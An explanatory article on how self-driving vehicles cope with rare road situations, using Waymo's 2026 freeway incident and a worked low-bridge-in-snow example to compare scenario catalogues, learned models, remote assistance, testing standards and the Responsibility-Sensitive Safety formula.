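# How self-driving vehicles handle rare and unforeseen road situations

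## The question and the terms it needs

On 6 November 2026, a robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers on Interstate 280 near San Francisco, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (WFTV, 2026). The officers were running a rolling road block, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the taxi briefly went onto the shoulder before police blocked that way too.

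In a self-driving vehicle, software steers, brakes and accelerates. A robotaxi is a taxi without a driver, so nobody sits at the wheel to correct the software's mistakes. Vehicles on public roads keep meeting situations that their designers did not foresee, and engineers disagree about how to prepare for them. Some think a developer can list the situations that matter in a scenario catalogue, which gives a range for each situation's variables, then test the vehicle against them and put a bound on the remaining risk. Others think no list will be enough, so the vehicle must generalise from what it has learned, adapt, or stop and ask a person.

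The dispute is mostly about how much an incomplete list leaves out, and less about whether a list can be complete. Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that the safety question is whether developers can catch enough odd situations, not all of them, for people to accept the residual risk, which is the risk left after developers have dealt with every problem they know of. Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, thinks the industry is easily a decade from that point, if it can get there at all. The motoring journalist Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, is more relaxed and expects companies to solve such situations as they meet them, through successive recalls. That approach also produces a list, but each situation is added only after it has occurred on roads where police officers and road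 workers are present.

The roboticist Brooks made a list of this kind when driverless taxis were still a plan. His essay *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* looks at the streets around his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and notes blocked one-way streets, police hand signals, closures missing from the map and the problem of towing an empty car.

Waymo's fleet is now large enough to meet rare situations often. Its recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles, which Rivers takes to be every driverless car the company runs. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) gives 15 metropolitan areas for the same month, while WFTV, relying on CNN, gives 13 operating areas. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, a record for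 the state. At that rate, a situation that occurs once in a million rides would occur in California about every three weeks. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the very many kinds of situation like this, each rare but together common enough to matter. A larger fleet will meet more of them, and *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Ramirez) relays a plan, from unnamed sources, for 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

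### How the vehicle drives

The textbook design has four stages, which the computer repeats many times a second.

Cameras, radar and lidar (a device that measures distance with laser light) first collect raw readings. Software, nowadays mostly neural networks, turns these into a description of the surroundings, such as the position and speed of a lorry, the position of a pedestrian and a red light ahead. Many vehicles also carry a detailed map that the company prepared beforehand. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) points out that such maps are weak at roadworks, where a sudden change to the carriageway means the map no longer matches the live readings.

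Prediction then estimates where everything that moves will be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible futures with a probability for each. Planning chooses a path and a speed for the vehicle. Control turns the path into commands for the steering, the motor and the brakes, and corrects small deviations from it.

A failure can begin at any of these stages and look much the same to a bystander. Suppose a car drives between cones into a closed lane. The sensing software may have missed the cones, or it may have detected them all but the planner gave more weight to another hazard, such as a fast car approaching from behind. Better cameras would help only in the first case.

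Planning is where designs differ most. A rule-based planner is software that chooses the path by rules and cost functions that engineers wrote. It generates candidate paths, throws out those that break a hard rule (no path may cross a solid object) and gives each of the others a score, of roughly this form:

cost = a × collision risk + b × delay + c × discomfort + d × traffic-law violations

The engineers set the weights a, b, c and d, and the vehicle follows the path with the lowest weighted sum. The terms in the sum limit how good that choice can be. If no term or rule covers a rolling road block, the planner treats the patrol car as another slow vehicle, which it can overtake to save time.

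An end-to-end model is a neural network that turns sensor data directly into a planned path, with no hand-written description of the world in between. Developers train it largely on recordings of human driving. For each of a very large number of examples, the model outputs a path, and the training procedure compares it with the path the human took and adjusts the network's internal numbers to shrink the difference. If the recordings contain enough drivers hanging back behind patrol cars, the model may learn to do the same without a hand-written rule, and it may also do so in similar situations. If the recordings contain no such drivers, engineers can't fix the gap by adding a missing line of code. Koopman thinks end-to-end learning makes sophisticated behaviour easier to get with less engineering at the start, but that bad behaviour can be arduous to remove because someone has to work out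 which training data would change it.

Deployed systems often combine rules and learning. A learned sensing and prediction system may feed a rule-based planner, or a learned planner may propose a path that hand-written checks can veto. Judging whether rules or learning failed in an incident therefore requires knowing what each part of the vehicle did.

### The limits around the driving

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times of day that engineers designed it to handle. No robotaxi company offers to drive anywhere in any weather, and a company can shrink its domain overnight. In November 2026, Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways in every market, although California had ordered it to do so only within the state.

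Things can still go wrong inside that domain. The minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually stopped, that the vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Stopping at a quiet kerb is safer than stopping in a live freeway lane, so simply stopping may not be enough.

Remote assistance is help from people at a distance, who answer queries from a vehicle or suggest a path but normally do not steer it directly. A query can be as basic as whether a traffic light is red, an example Koopman gives.

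### What counts as an edge case

People who argue about edge cases often mean different things by the term. In general engineering, an edge case is a problem that occurs when a variable is at its maximum or minimum, such as the heaviest load or the lowest temperature. In discussions of self-driving cars, it has come to mean any rare or unusual situation, extreme or not. Koopman thinks this usage is harmful because people easily take "rare" to mean "unimportant", and companies use the term when an embarrassing video appears. He proposes instead to define an edge case as something that the training data under-represent or omit.

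A situation can fit one of these definitions and not another. High-visibility vests are neither rare nor extreme, yet they are an edge case for a vehicle whose developers kept it away from construction zones during training. Koopman's team found a similar problem in an early perception system, which had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because nobody had trained it in rain or around roadworks. The rolling road block is also familiar to the Highway Patrol, even though it is unusual for any one driver.

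To show how data can fall short, Koopman imagines a system whose developers have collected two clusters of driving data, one from dry days and one from wet days. After the rain stops, the road is damp, a condition between the two clusters. With no examples of damp roads, the system may arbitrarily treat the road as fully dry or fully wet. A flooded road lies far outside both clusters, so the system has no basis for extending what it has learned. Engineers call both conditions out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data on which a model was trained. The usual remedy is to collect more data, which seems feasible for damp roads. But dry roads can also be slippery because of spilled oil or sand. These hazards are part of ordinary dry-weather driving but are so uncommon that a large sample may contain none, so a developer could examine a thorough collection of dry-day data and see no gap.

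NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a form that Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, records a real encounter with flooding. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded and impassable stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. As a stopgap, Waymo tightened the weather limits on where its cars may operate and updated their maps. Every affected vehicle had the change by that same date (NHTSA, 2026).

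Other edge cases involve only familiar things, such as a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any decent training set includes. If the pole stands in the ground and the person is just resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross, and go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The difference is whether the pole is fixed to the ground. Other clues may help, such as bright clothing or a visible work site, but the work site may be round a corner, and a map that shows the permanent signs may be wrong or missing. Koopman also describes school crossings, where a paddle held out means stay stopped and one hanging at someone's side means nothing, and a student wearing a T-shirt with a large stop sign printed on it.

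These combinations are harder to catalogue than floods. A developer can add "flooded road" as an entry with a range of depths. An entry for "person near stop sign" helps only if it also lists the details that change the right response, so someone must already have thought of them.

Koopman writes that, unless equipment was defective, any mistake by the vehicle shows by definition that it met an edge case. He expects objections, and two are fair. The term can be applied with confidence only after a mistake, and a badly chosen weight in a rule-based planner is wrongly classed as a gap in training data. The second problem goes away if an edge case is defined slightly more widely, as a situation that a driving system may mishandle because its design or its training data cover it poorly. Such a situation need not be rare on the road. As in Koopman's definition, edge cases are relative to a particular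 system. Two companies' cars on the same street can have different ones, and each software update may change the set, so a developer could not use even an excellent catalogue of unusual road events to determine which of them its own vehicle will get wrong.

### What "adaptive" can mean

"Adaptive" is just as ambiguous. Adaptive cruise control, which has been in ordinary cars for years, slows the car when the one ahead slows. Its program doesn't change when this happens, and its engineers foresaw the situation. A different kind of adaptation matters for unforeseen situations, and the word covers at least three different arrangements.

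In the most ambitious of them, the vehicle itself changes its behaviour on the spot in response to something new. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, say that the system must detect, characterise and accommodate the change by itself, in real time and with little experience of the new conditions. They distinguish this from adaptation that goes through developers, and use autonomous driving as an example of the latter. A company gathers data from many vehicles that all started out the same, retrains the software and sends out a new version. By their account, the industry's normal way of learning from surprises is not open-world adaptation.

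The distinction matters most to whoever encounters an unforeseen situation first. Retraining can spread the lesson of one car's mistake to thousands of others, which no human driver can do, but it comes too late for the car that made the mistake. Changing the limits of operation is quicker than retraining, but it also depends on developers. When Waymo did this after the flood, it kept its cars away from places where they might encounter another flood but did not make them any better at handling one.

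A system can also cope with novelty without adapting. Holder and colleagues report that some systems in a research programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency, continued to perform well after a change because their method did not depend on the details that had changed. Similarly, a car that had learned to keep behind any police car with its lights on could handle its first rolling road block without adapting. This is generalisation, and it may well be all that companies mean when they advertise "adaptive" driving.

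In the remaining arrangement, the vehicle requests help from a remote assistant, who looks at the scene and supplies the judgement the software lacks so that the trip can continue. For this reason, Koopman regards present robotaxi services as a hybrid of computer and human driver. Unlike retraining, remote assistance can help during the event, provided that the software detects that it needs help and there is time to wait for an answer. But each answer helps only one car on one occasion. Unless developers also make use of it, the next car to reach the same worker with the same sign will have to request help again.

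## A worked example: a bridge with less clearance because of snow

A low bridge in winter shows how these approaches differ, because the right decision depends on a few inches of clearance. Traffic packs snow into a hard layer, which raises a truck and leaves less room between it and the bridge. The sign on the bridge still shows the same height as in summer.

The following numbers are only an illustration. The lowest beam is 14 ft 3 in above the bare road, the sign gives 14 ft 0 in, and the truck's load reaches 13 ft 11 in. The room above the load is:

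room = bare clearance − depth of packed snow − height of load

On a bare road, the truck clears the beam by 4 inches. With 3 inches of packed snow, it clears the beam by 1 inch. With 5 inches, the load is 1 inch too tall and hits the beam. In all three cases, the clearance posted on the sign is 1 inch more than the height of the loaded truck.

The 3-inch difference between sign and beam is realistic. NJDOT's *Clarifications to Vertical Underclearance Posting Requirements*, a bridge inspection memo from New Jersey's transport department, requires every posted height to be at least 3 inches below the lowest measured clearance. In its example, a bridge with 14 ft 3 in of clearance has a 14 ft 0 in sign. The memo gives snowpack and the bounce of a vehicle's suspension as the reasons for the margin.

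A truck that obeys the sign is safe as long as the total loss of clearance is no more than the margin. In a survey of state agencies for the National Academies' *Prevention and Mitigation of Bridge and Tunnel Strikes* (2025), Texas said it uses the same 3-inch margin to leave room for future layers of asphalt. If repaving has already taken up 2 inches, only 1 inch is left for snow. Eleven states reported a 3-inch margin, the most common answer, but margins ranged from 1 inch to New York's 12. With a 12-inch margin, the sign on the example bridge would read 13 ft 3 in, and the truck would have to take another route in any weather.

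### Five designs at the same bridge

| Design | What it compares | 3 in of snow (truck fits) | 5 in of snow (truck does not fit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map lookup | Load, 13 ft 11 in, with posted height, 14 ft 0 in | Drives under | Hits the beam |
| Lookup with a 6-inch margin | Load plus margin, 14 ft 5 in, with posted height, 14 ft 0 in | Takes another route | Takes another route |
| Direct measurement, free of error | Load, 13 ft 11 in, with present gap, 14 ft 0 in or 13 ft 10 in | Drives under | Stops |
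| Learned model that has never seen the case | Nothing explicit | Probably drives under | Probably hits the beam |
| Stopping and asking | Depends on what prompts the question | Waits, if prompted | Waits, if prompted |

A map lookup uses the truck's position, its height and the posted height of each bridge on the route. It doesn't account for snow, so the result is the same whether the snow is 3, 5 or 10 inches deep. The stored bridge heights can also be wrong when the road is bare. The Texas transport department's manual, *Measuring Vertical Clearance*, requires new measurements whenever resurfacing or rebuilding changes the clearance, but the old figure stays in the map until someone takes them. To keep up with snow, someone would have to measure again after every snowfall and thaw. Some bridges are missing from maps altogether. Michigan's annual map for truck operators lists only state-owned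 structures with less than 14 ft of clearance, so it would leave out the example bridge.

A fixed margin makes up for some of this without any information about the weather. *Trucks & Bridges*, advice to drivers from the truck leasing company Penske, recommends adding at least half a foot to the truck's height to allow for resurfacing and hard-packed snow and ice. The example truck then counts as 14 ft 5 in and has to take another route. Any truck that passes this test has at least 9 inches of clearance on a bare road, 6 from its own margin and 3 from the sign, so it still fits under the beam with several inches of snow on the road. But the example truck must also avoid the bridge in July, when it would clear the beam by 4 inches. A 1-inch margin would keep the route open, but the truck would hit the beam at 5 inches of snow. Whoever sets the margin has to decide in advance how much lost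 clearance to allow for.

Direct measurement replaces the posted height with the measured gap between the current road surface and the beam. The software does not have to identify what shrank the gap, but its sensors must locate the top of the packed snow and the lowest beam while the truck still has room to stop. From 200 ft away, an error of about a fortieth of a degree in the angle between the two changes the result by an inch. If the total error can reach 2 inches either way, then with 5 inches of snow the true gap of 13 ft 10 in could be measured as 14 ft 0 in, and the truck would hit the beam. To prevent this, the software must require a reading more than 2 inches above the height of the load, which will often stop the truck at 3 inches of snow, when it would have fitted. This design therefore also needs a margin, but only to cover sensor error.

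A truck can also hit a bridge when the gap is taller than its load, if the road dips under the bridge. A long trailer is rigid, so when its wheels stand on either side of a dip, the middle of its roof is further above the road than usual. For axles a distance L apart in a curved dip of radius R, the extra height is about L²/(8R), or 3 inches for axles 40 ft apart and a radius of 800 ft. If the example bridge crossed the bottom of such a dip, the truck would clear it by 1 inch on bare asphalt. With 2 inches of snow, the truck would hit the bridge, even though a perfect sensor would measure a gap 2 inches taller than the load.

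HSE's *Height restrictions*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that changes in gradient may reduce headroom. Idealease's *How is Your Overhead?*, from another truck leasing company, describes a truck that fits under a bridge on the way in but hits it when the rising road on the far side pushes its body up. Protective Insurance's *avoid low clearance collisions* warns that trailers can also bounce on rough surfaces, especially when empty. The truck therefore has to predict the path of its whole roof and find the smallest distance between that path and the bridge.

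A learned model that was never trained on reduced clearance has no clearance figure to compare with the truck's height. Its training recordings would show trucks passing under bridges whose posted clearance exceeds their height, and trucks slowing down on snow, so the truck would most likely slow down and still hit the bridge. The model might do better by generalising from similar cases, such as trucks creeping under low branches. But 3 inches of snow and 5 inches look almost identical from the cab, and the truck should go ahead at 3 inches and turn away at 5. General caution would make it turn away in both cases, so the model would need something close to a measurement to tell them apart. A vision-language-action model, which produces written reasoning as well as a driving path, might draw on printed warnings about snow, but it would need one too.

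A truck that stops to ask for help must first detect that it might not fit under the bridge. If it relies on the posted height, it has an inch to spare and no reason to ask. Its engineers could make it ask whenever the load comes within 6 inches of the posted height, but that is still a fixed margin, except that the truck asks a person instead of taking a detour. The truck also needs somewhere to stop before it reaches the bridge. Reversing against traffic is risky enough that Idealease advises drivers to call the police for help. The person it asks must also be able to tell whether it fits. A remote assistant can see the snow and the sign on a camera but can't judge an inch of clearance at the beam, so they should send the truck another way. Someone at the roadside with a measuring pole could judge the clearance more accurately.

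### A hazard that people had already written down

A trained truck driver should know about this hazard. The overhead-space section of the American commercial driver manual, reproduced in the Georgia Department of Driver Services' *Section 2.7.4*, tells drivers not to assume that posted heights are correct, since repaving or packed snow may have reduced the clearance. It also warns that an empty van rides higher than a loaded one, and tells drivers who are unsure to take another route. The Massachusetts edition of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators' *Commercial Driver's License Manual* (2025) has the same wording. Penske's *7 Ways To Avoid Low-Clearance Accidents* repeats the warning and adds that road crews raise the surface without changing the signs.

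This is encouraging for developers who want to list situations in advance, because they could have found this one in a manual for new drivers. But it is weak evidence that such lists can be complete, because an example taken from a manual can't show how many hazards are missing from every manual. According to its copyright page, this manual "does not contemplate every possible situation a driver may encounter". The snowy bridge is also an edge case mainly for a truck that looks up the clearance on a map, and much less so for one that measures the gap.

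### Listing causes or measuring what matters

Engineers can prepare a truck for this hazard by listing the causes of lost clearance or by measuring the clearance itself. The driver manuals already list many of these causes, namely snow, ice, new asphalt, an empty van and a tilted road. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) adds dump beds and crane booms that drivers have accidentally left raised. To use the list, the software needs an estimate for every item, such as the depth of the snow, the date of the last resurfacing and the weight of the load, and the total will be wrong if the list is missing a cause.

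A truck that measures the gap between road and beam can handle low clearance from causes that nobody listed, such as scaffolding under the bridge. It also has to measure its own height, because a truck with its dump bed raised could hit the bridge even though the gap hasn't changed.

Listing causes works better than listing places. The National Academies' *Bridge and Tunnel Strikes* (2025), a guide for road agencies, maps the strikes in one region of Maine from 2017 to 2021. The strikes rarely cluster and tend to happen in different places each year, but the contributing factors stay much the same. The guide therefore advises agencies to look for risky bridges before trucks hit them. The Maine figures are weak evidence for this approach, because the factors include a rural setting and a level road, which may describe most bridges in the region, including those that nobody hits.

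Measurement also has a limit, because engineers must first know that clearance matters. Even a perfect gap sensor can't show whether a weak bridge will carry the truck's weight. Engineers would have to add weight as another quantity to check, then tyre grip, and so on, so they would again be writing a list. It should be shorter than a list of causes, since many causes act through each quantity.

A more general rule can shorten the list further. A planner that rejects any path through a solid object will avoid bridges, branches and hanging cables without a separate entry for each, as long as it works in three dimensions and has the correct height for the vehicle and its load. If it works on a flat plan of the road, someone still has to anticipate bridges. Formal safety rules apply similar reasoning to the gaps between vehicles, using equations to set the required distances.

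### How often human drivers hit bridges

Drivers often hit bridges despite the warnings. Network Rail, which owns Britain's railway infrastructure, recorded 1,706 strikes on railway bridges in the year to March 2026, about one every five hours, according to Nation.Cymru's *Vehicles hit railway bridges 72 times across Wales and the borders*. The strikes cost about £13.25 million. Network Rail recorded 1,666 strikes the year before, according to its *Figures reveal Scottish regions with most bridge strikes* (2025).

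American totals are harder to interpret. The National Academies guide gives an average of about 14,500 bridge crashes a year, with 220 deaths and 4,700 injuries. Those crashes involve cars as well as trucks, and piers and railings as well as overhead beams, so over-height loads account for only some of them. Penske, citing NHTSA, counts 12 deadly bridge strikes involving large trucks from 2014 to 2018.

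State agencies' counts of bridge strikes on the same roads can differ. For 2019 to 2021, Indiana's transport department reported an average of 40 bridge strikes a year, and the state's criminal justice institute reported 681. In the National Academies survey, 18 of 25 respondents thought that strikes were underreported, and Michigan's respondent said that the state discovers most of them only at the next routine inspection. None of these figures is a rate of strikes per trip under a low bridge, which a fair comparison with automated trucks would require.

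Snow seems to play a small part in bridge strikes. Of the 22 survey respondents who rated it, 19 put changes in road level from snow or other weather among the less likely primary causes. Fourteen of 22 thought drivers not knowing their load's height was very likely a primary cause. In Britain, Network Rail also found that 43% of lorry drivers admitted not measuring their vehicle before setting off, and that 52% did not consider low bridges when planning a route, according to Business Motoring's *Fleet operators warned as bridge strikes peak in October*.

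These opinions and admissions are weaker evidence than crash investigations would be. If they are roughly right, a simple map lookup with the correct truck height would prevent many of the strikes that human drivers cause, but it would not account for snow. A fleet of trucks using this lookup could hit fewer bridges than human drivers do and still hit one in conditions that a careful driver would have recognised from the manual.

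### Automated trucks in snow

Mihelic (2026) follows new technology for a freight-efficiency organisation. In *Working on trucking's chain gang*, he expects automated trucks in a snowstorm to pull over to the edge of the highway with their lights flashing and wait for their sensors to clear, for remote instructions, or for a person to come and fit snow chains. He doubts that "edge case" is the right name for a need that arises nearly everywhere, nearly every year.

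If he is right, many trucks would stop for the weather long before they reached a low bridge. But packed snow can outlast the storm. A truck could set out the next morning under a clear sky, with clean sensors, and still be driving on 5 inches of packed snow when it reaches the bridge.

Mihelic's column is opinion and contains no test data. The outcomes for the five designs are predictions based on how each design works. A track test could check them fairly cheaply. Engineers would hang a soft dummy beam over a road, lower it an inch at a time, and record the height at which the truck will no longer drive under it. They would have to repeat the test on real packed snow to find out whether the sensors can locate its surface.

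## The case for listing situations in advance

A single track test with a dummy beam can represent many causes of low clearance. Engineers who want to list situations in advance hope to cover most of what happens on the road in the same way, by listing classes of events rather than every event. An entry in a scenario catalogue describes one class, such as a car from the next lane moving into the gap ahead, and gives a range for each variable: both cars' speeds, the length of the gap, and the time the other car takes to cross the line. The entry covers countless possible events, most of which have never happened.

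The developer partly controls how many classes of situation it has to list. A company that keeps its cars off freeways can leave out everything that happens only there, and one that operates only in warm cities can leave out ice. The catalogue has to cover only the roads, weather and speeds the developer has chosen, which is a much smaller job than covering all driving. Once the vehicle passes its tests for one set of roads, the company works through the classes that the next set would add.

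The obvious alternative to listing situations in advance is to drive until the statistics show that the car is safe, but that can take too long. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) assumes that human drivers cause one fatality per million hours of driving and that the public will want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. At 30 mph, a developer would need to drive about 30 billion miles to show this, and would have to start again after changing even one line of the planning software. The distance depends on the assumed thousandfold target. By the same reckoning, showing that a car matches human drivers would take 30 million miles, which a large fleet could drive.

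### Describing the road in layers

An engineer who lists situations from memory will forget some, so a fixed structure helps. PEGASUS, a German research project on automated highway driving, used a six-layer model. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extended it to city streets.

| Layer | What it holds | Examples |
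|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, potholes, permanent signs |
| 2 | Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, bridges |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadwork signs, a fallen tree, markings under snow |
| 4 | Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals, a rolling ball |
| 5 | Environmental conditions | Fog, wind, an icy road |
| 6 | Digital information | The state of a traffic light, messages between vehicles |

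A tree belongs to layer 2 while it stands, to layer 4 while it falls and to layer 3 once it lies on the road. Sorting objects this way lets engineers hold a junction fixed and change one layer at a time, so they can test it in fog, then with roadworks, then with both. An empty layer also prompts them to think about what might go in it.

The prompts have limits. Scholtes and colleagues offer the entries in each layer as examples, not as a full inventory. They also restrict the model to what someone could physically observe, which excludes goals and expected behaviour. An engineer could record that a road worker is holding the pole of a stop sign, but nothing in the layers would show that this detail matters. The snowy bridge has a similar problem, because its clearance depends on entries in several layers.

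### From a description to a set of tests

*Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34502, 2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, sets out how to get from such a description to a test result. The developer first decides what safety property the tests have to show, then specifies the space of relevant scenarios and looks within it for risk factors, meaning conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. Any scenario with at least one risk factor counts as critical. The developer next chooses test scenarios that cover the space, fixes a value for every variable, assigns each test to a suitable platform such as a simulator or a track, runs it and evaluates the outcome.

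Engineers following ISO 34502 search for hazardous scenarios from two starting points, the road and the system itself. They might ask what other drivers could do at a slip road, or what a particular radar is bad at detecting. Starting from the system matters because edge cases differ from one system to another. The standard's annex on perception problems is about 20 pages long, compared with six for the annex on traffic.

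The standard applies only to limited-access highways. Interstate 280, where Waymo's taxi met the rolling road block, is one, but most robotaxi trips also use city streets. The standard also has an annex on random testing, within constraints, to find critical scenarios that nobody knew about, so its systematic steps evidently are not expected to find everything.

A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the cause may be incomplete requirements or a technical limitation, and that a particular circumstance, which engineers call a triggering condition, then leads to the dangerous behaviour. If a camera loses contrast when it faces the sun, that is a technical limitation, and a low sun is its triggering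 condition.

Developers who follow ISO 21448 sort scenarios into four areas, based on whether they know about a scenario and whether it causes hazardous behaviour. Suppose a developer has never thought about rolling road blocks, and its car would try to overtake one. That scenario is in the unknown hazardous area. Once an engineer thinks of the scenario or a car encounters it, it moves to the known hazardous area. The developer can then change the software, or restrict where the car drives so that it never meets a rolling road block. Developers aim to shrink both hazardous areas, especially the unknown one.

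*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A developer could remove a thousand freak events from the unknown area and reduce risk less than by removing one that happens every week. The developer therefore has to weigh how often each known scenario occurs and how badly it could end, and use statistical testing to show that the unknown ones add little risk. This testing still requires driving a great many miles to cover whatever the catalogue has missed, although the catalogue was supposed to make that unnecessary.

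*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of methods for generating test scenarios, notes that ISO 21448 gives no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk. The standard also requires developers to monitor vehicles in the field after launch, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

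UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, also requires the developer to write a safety case, a structured set of claims about why the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard provides long lists of hazards and common oversights, and the developer must deal with each one or explain why it does not apply. It does not prescribe particular tests or a pass mark. An independent assessor then checks the case. This makes omissions easier for an outsider to spot, although the lists can have gaps too.

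All of these standards can be used without a complete list of scenarios. Their users accept that some scenarios will remain unknown and agree to show that the risk from them is small.

### The arithmetic of coverage

Even a short list of factors produces too many combinations to test. Suppose engineers describe a scenario by ten factors, such as road surface, light and traffic density, and allow five values for each. That gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. A single simulator running one combination a minute would need more than 18 years to get through them all.

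Testers avoid this by covering all pairs of values. Ten factors make 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are only 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs of values to cover. Every test sets all ten factors and so covers 45 pairs of values. At least 25 tests are necessary, because any two factors have 25 combinations and each test covers just one of them.

Forty-five tests are enough to cover every combination of values for any two of the ten factors. The engineers group the factors into five pairs and number each factor's values from 1 to 5. In the first 25 tests, the two factors in a pair always have the same number, and a standard grid arrangement gives any two pairs every combination of numbers. This leaves only the 20 combinations within each pair in which the two numbers differ. Each of the remaining 20 tests covers a new one of these combinations in every pair.

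If covering pairs seems too weak, engineers can cover triples. There are 15,000 triples of values, and covering them takes at least 125 tests, still a tiny fraction of the 9.8 million possible combinations.

Pairwise testing assumes that failures need only a few factors to coincide. If a car fails whenever the road is icy and a pedestrian is present, whatever the other eight factors are, a pairwise set of tests is certain to include that combination. If the failure needs four factors, the tests will probably miss it. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives the example of an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Four factors with five values each have 625 combinations, and 45 tests can include at most 45 of them. The snowy bridge needs at least three factors (a tall load, a low beam and deep snow), so pairwise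 tests could miss it too.

The evidence for the assumption comes mainly from ordinary software, where one or two settings are enough to trigger many bugs. This is only an analogy for driving, because sensing software responds to images, which vary in far more ways than ten factors can describe. Koopman and colleagues give the example of light haze, which a person would hardly notice but which could make perception fail. Testing would easily reveal this failure if haze were a listed factor, but otherwise no combination of the listed factors would reveal it. Testing can also miss a failure that lies between two of the values chosen for a factor.

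Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are sceptical for a related reason. Testing by scenario assumes that a car that passes one test will pass similar ones, and they call the arguments for this assumption "weak at best". Developers may also tune the car to pass the tests without improving how it handles other situations.

### Limiting behaviour instead of listing causes

The proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model limits what a car may do in any situation. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into equations, starting from five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must take care where it cannot see well, and avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

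The rule about hitting a car from behind becomes a minimum following distance:

distance = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w is the speed of the car in front. The car behind has a response time of ρ, accelerates at no more than a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking expected from the car in front. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The formula describes a bad case, in which the front car brakes at B while the car behind is still speeding up and then brakes only at b.

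Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, about 45 mph. The car behind accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5 s response time, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the car behind covers 10 m at its original speed, plus 0.25 m from accelerating, and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs another 55.1 m to stop. The formula subtracts the 25 m the front car takes to stop, giving a minimum distance of 40.4 m.

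The calculation does not depend on why the front car brakes, so 40.4 m is enough whether it brakes for a deer, a loose wheel or no reason at all. The proof begins with the car at a safe gap. If the gap becomes too short, the car must brake as the rule prescribes, and the formula ensures that it either stops or regains a safe gap without touching the car in front. The same reasoning then applies again. The car can do the calculation separately for each of its neighbours and obey the strictest result. For motion along the lane, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports that a check with KeYmaera X, software for proving theorems about moving systems, confirmed that cars obeying the model do not collide.

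The proof holds only while the parameters are right. If ice cuts the car's braking from 4 to 2 m/s², it needs 110.25 m to stop from 21 m/s instead of 55.1 m, and the minimum following distance rises to 95.5 m. A car whose software is still set to 4 m/s² will keep a gap of 40.4 m and comply with its rule. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², perhaps because it is already on dry road, the car behind will hit it at about 15 m/s, or 33 mph. If ice also halves the front car's braking, the minimum is 70.5 m, still far more than the 40.4 m gap.

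Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for different parameters on wet roads, ice and snow. The car must then detect the ice and estimate its grip, and it would have to do the same for spilled oil, wet leaves or anything else that makes a road slippery. So unforeseen conditions still matter, despite the formula, because the correct value of b depends on them. Koopman and colleagues raise this doubt about formal proofs in general, since a proof's assumptions can have edge cases too.

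A car that always assumed the worst would leave 95 m in front of it on a dry city road, which would encourage other drivers to cut in. If it assumed that the car ahead could stop instantly, it would have to treat every moving car as a parked one, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would not allow traffic to flow normally. The fixed margin at the bridge involves the same trade-off. They want regulators to choose reasonable values for these assumptions.

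The method still helps people who list situations in advance, because they can replace an open-ended list of reasons for sudden braking with four numbers and concentrate on what could make those numbers wrong. But the car can apply the formula only to objects that its sensing software has detected and located correctly.

### Finding the next entries

Mobileye, where Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors developed the formula, now also promotes a way to find weaknesses in sensing. Its 2026 blog post *Diagnosing the long tail* describes two tools, one of which, Meteor, uses AI models to search millions of hours of recorded driving for mistakes. In the company's example, the driving system overlooks small, low objects that blend into the road. Meteor proposes an explanation, searches the recordings for similar scenes, and checks whether the system performs poorly on those too. If it does, Meteor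 selects scenes for further training.

Real examples may be scarce, so the other tool, Genario, generates artificial ones. It places obstacles of different shapes and sizes at different points on the road, then varies the light and weather. Together the tools are supposed to turn a single mistake into a catalogue entry, which describes a class of situations with a range for each variable.

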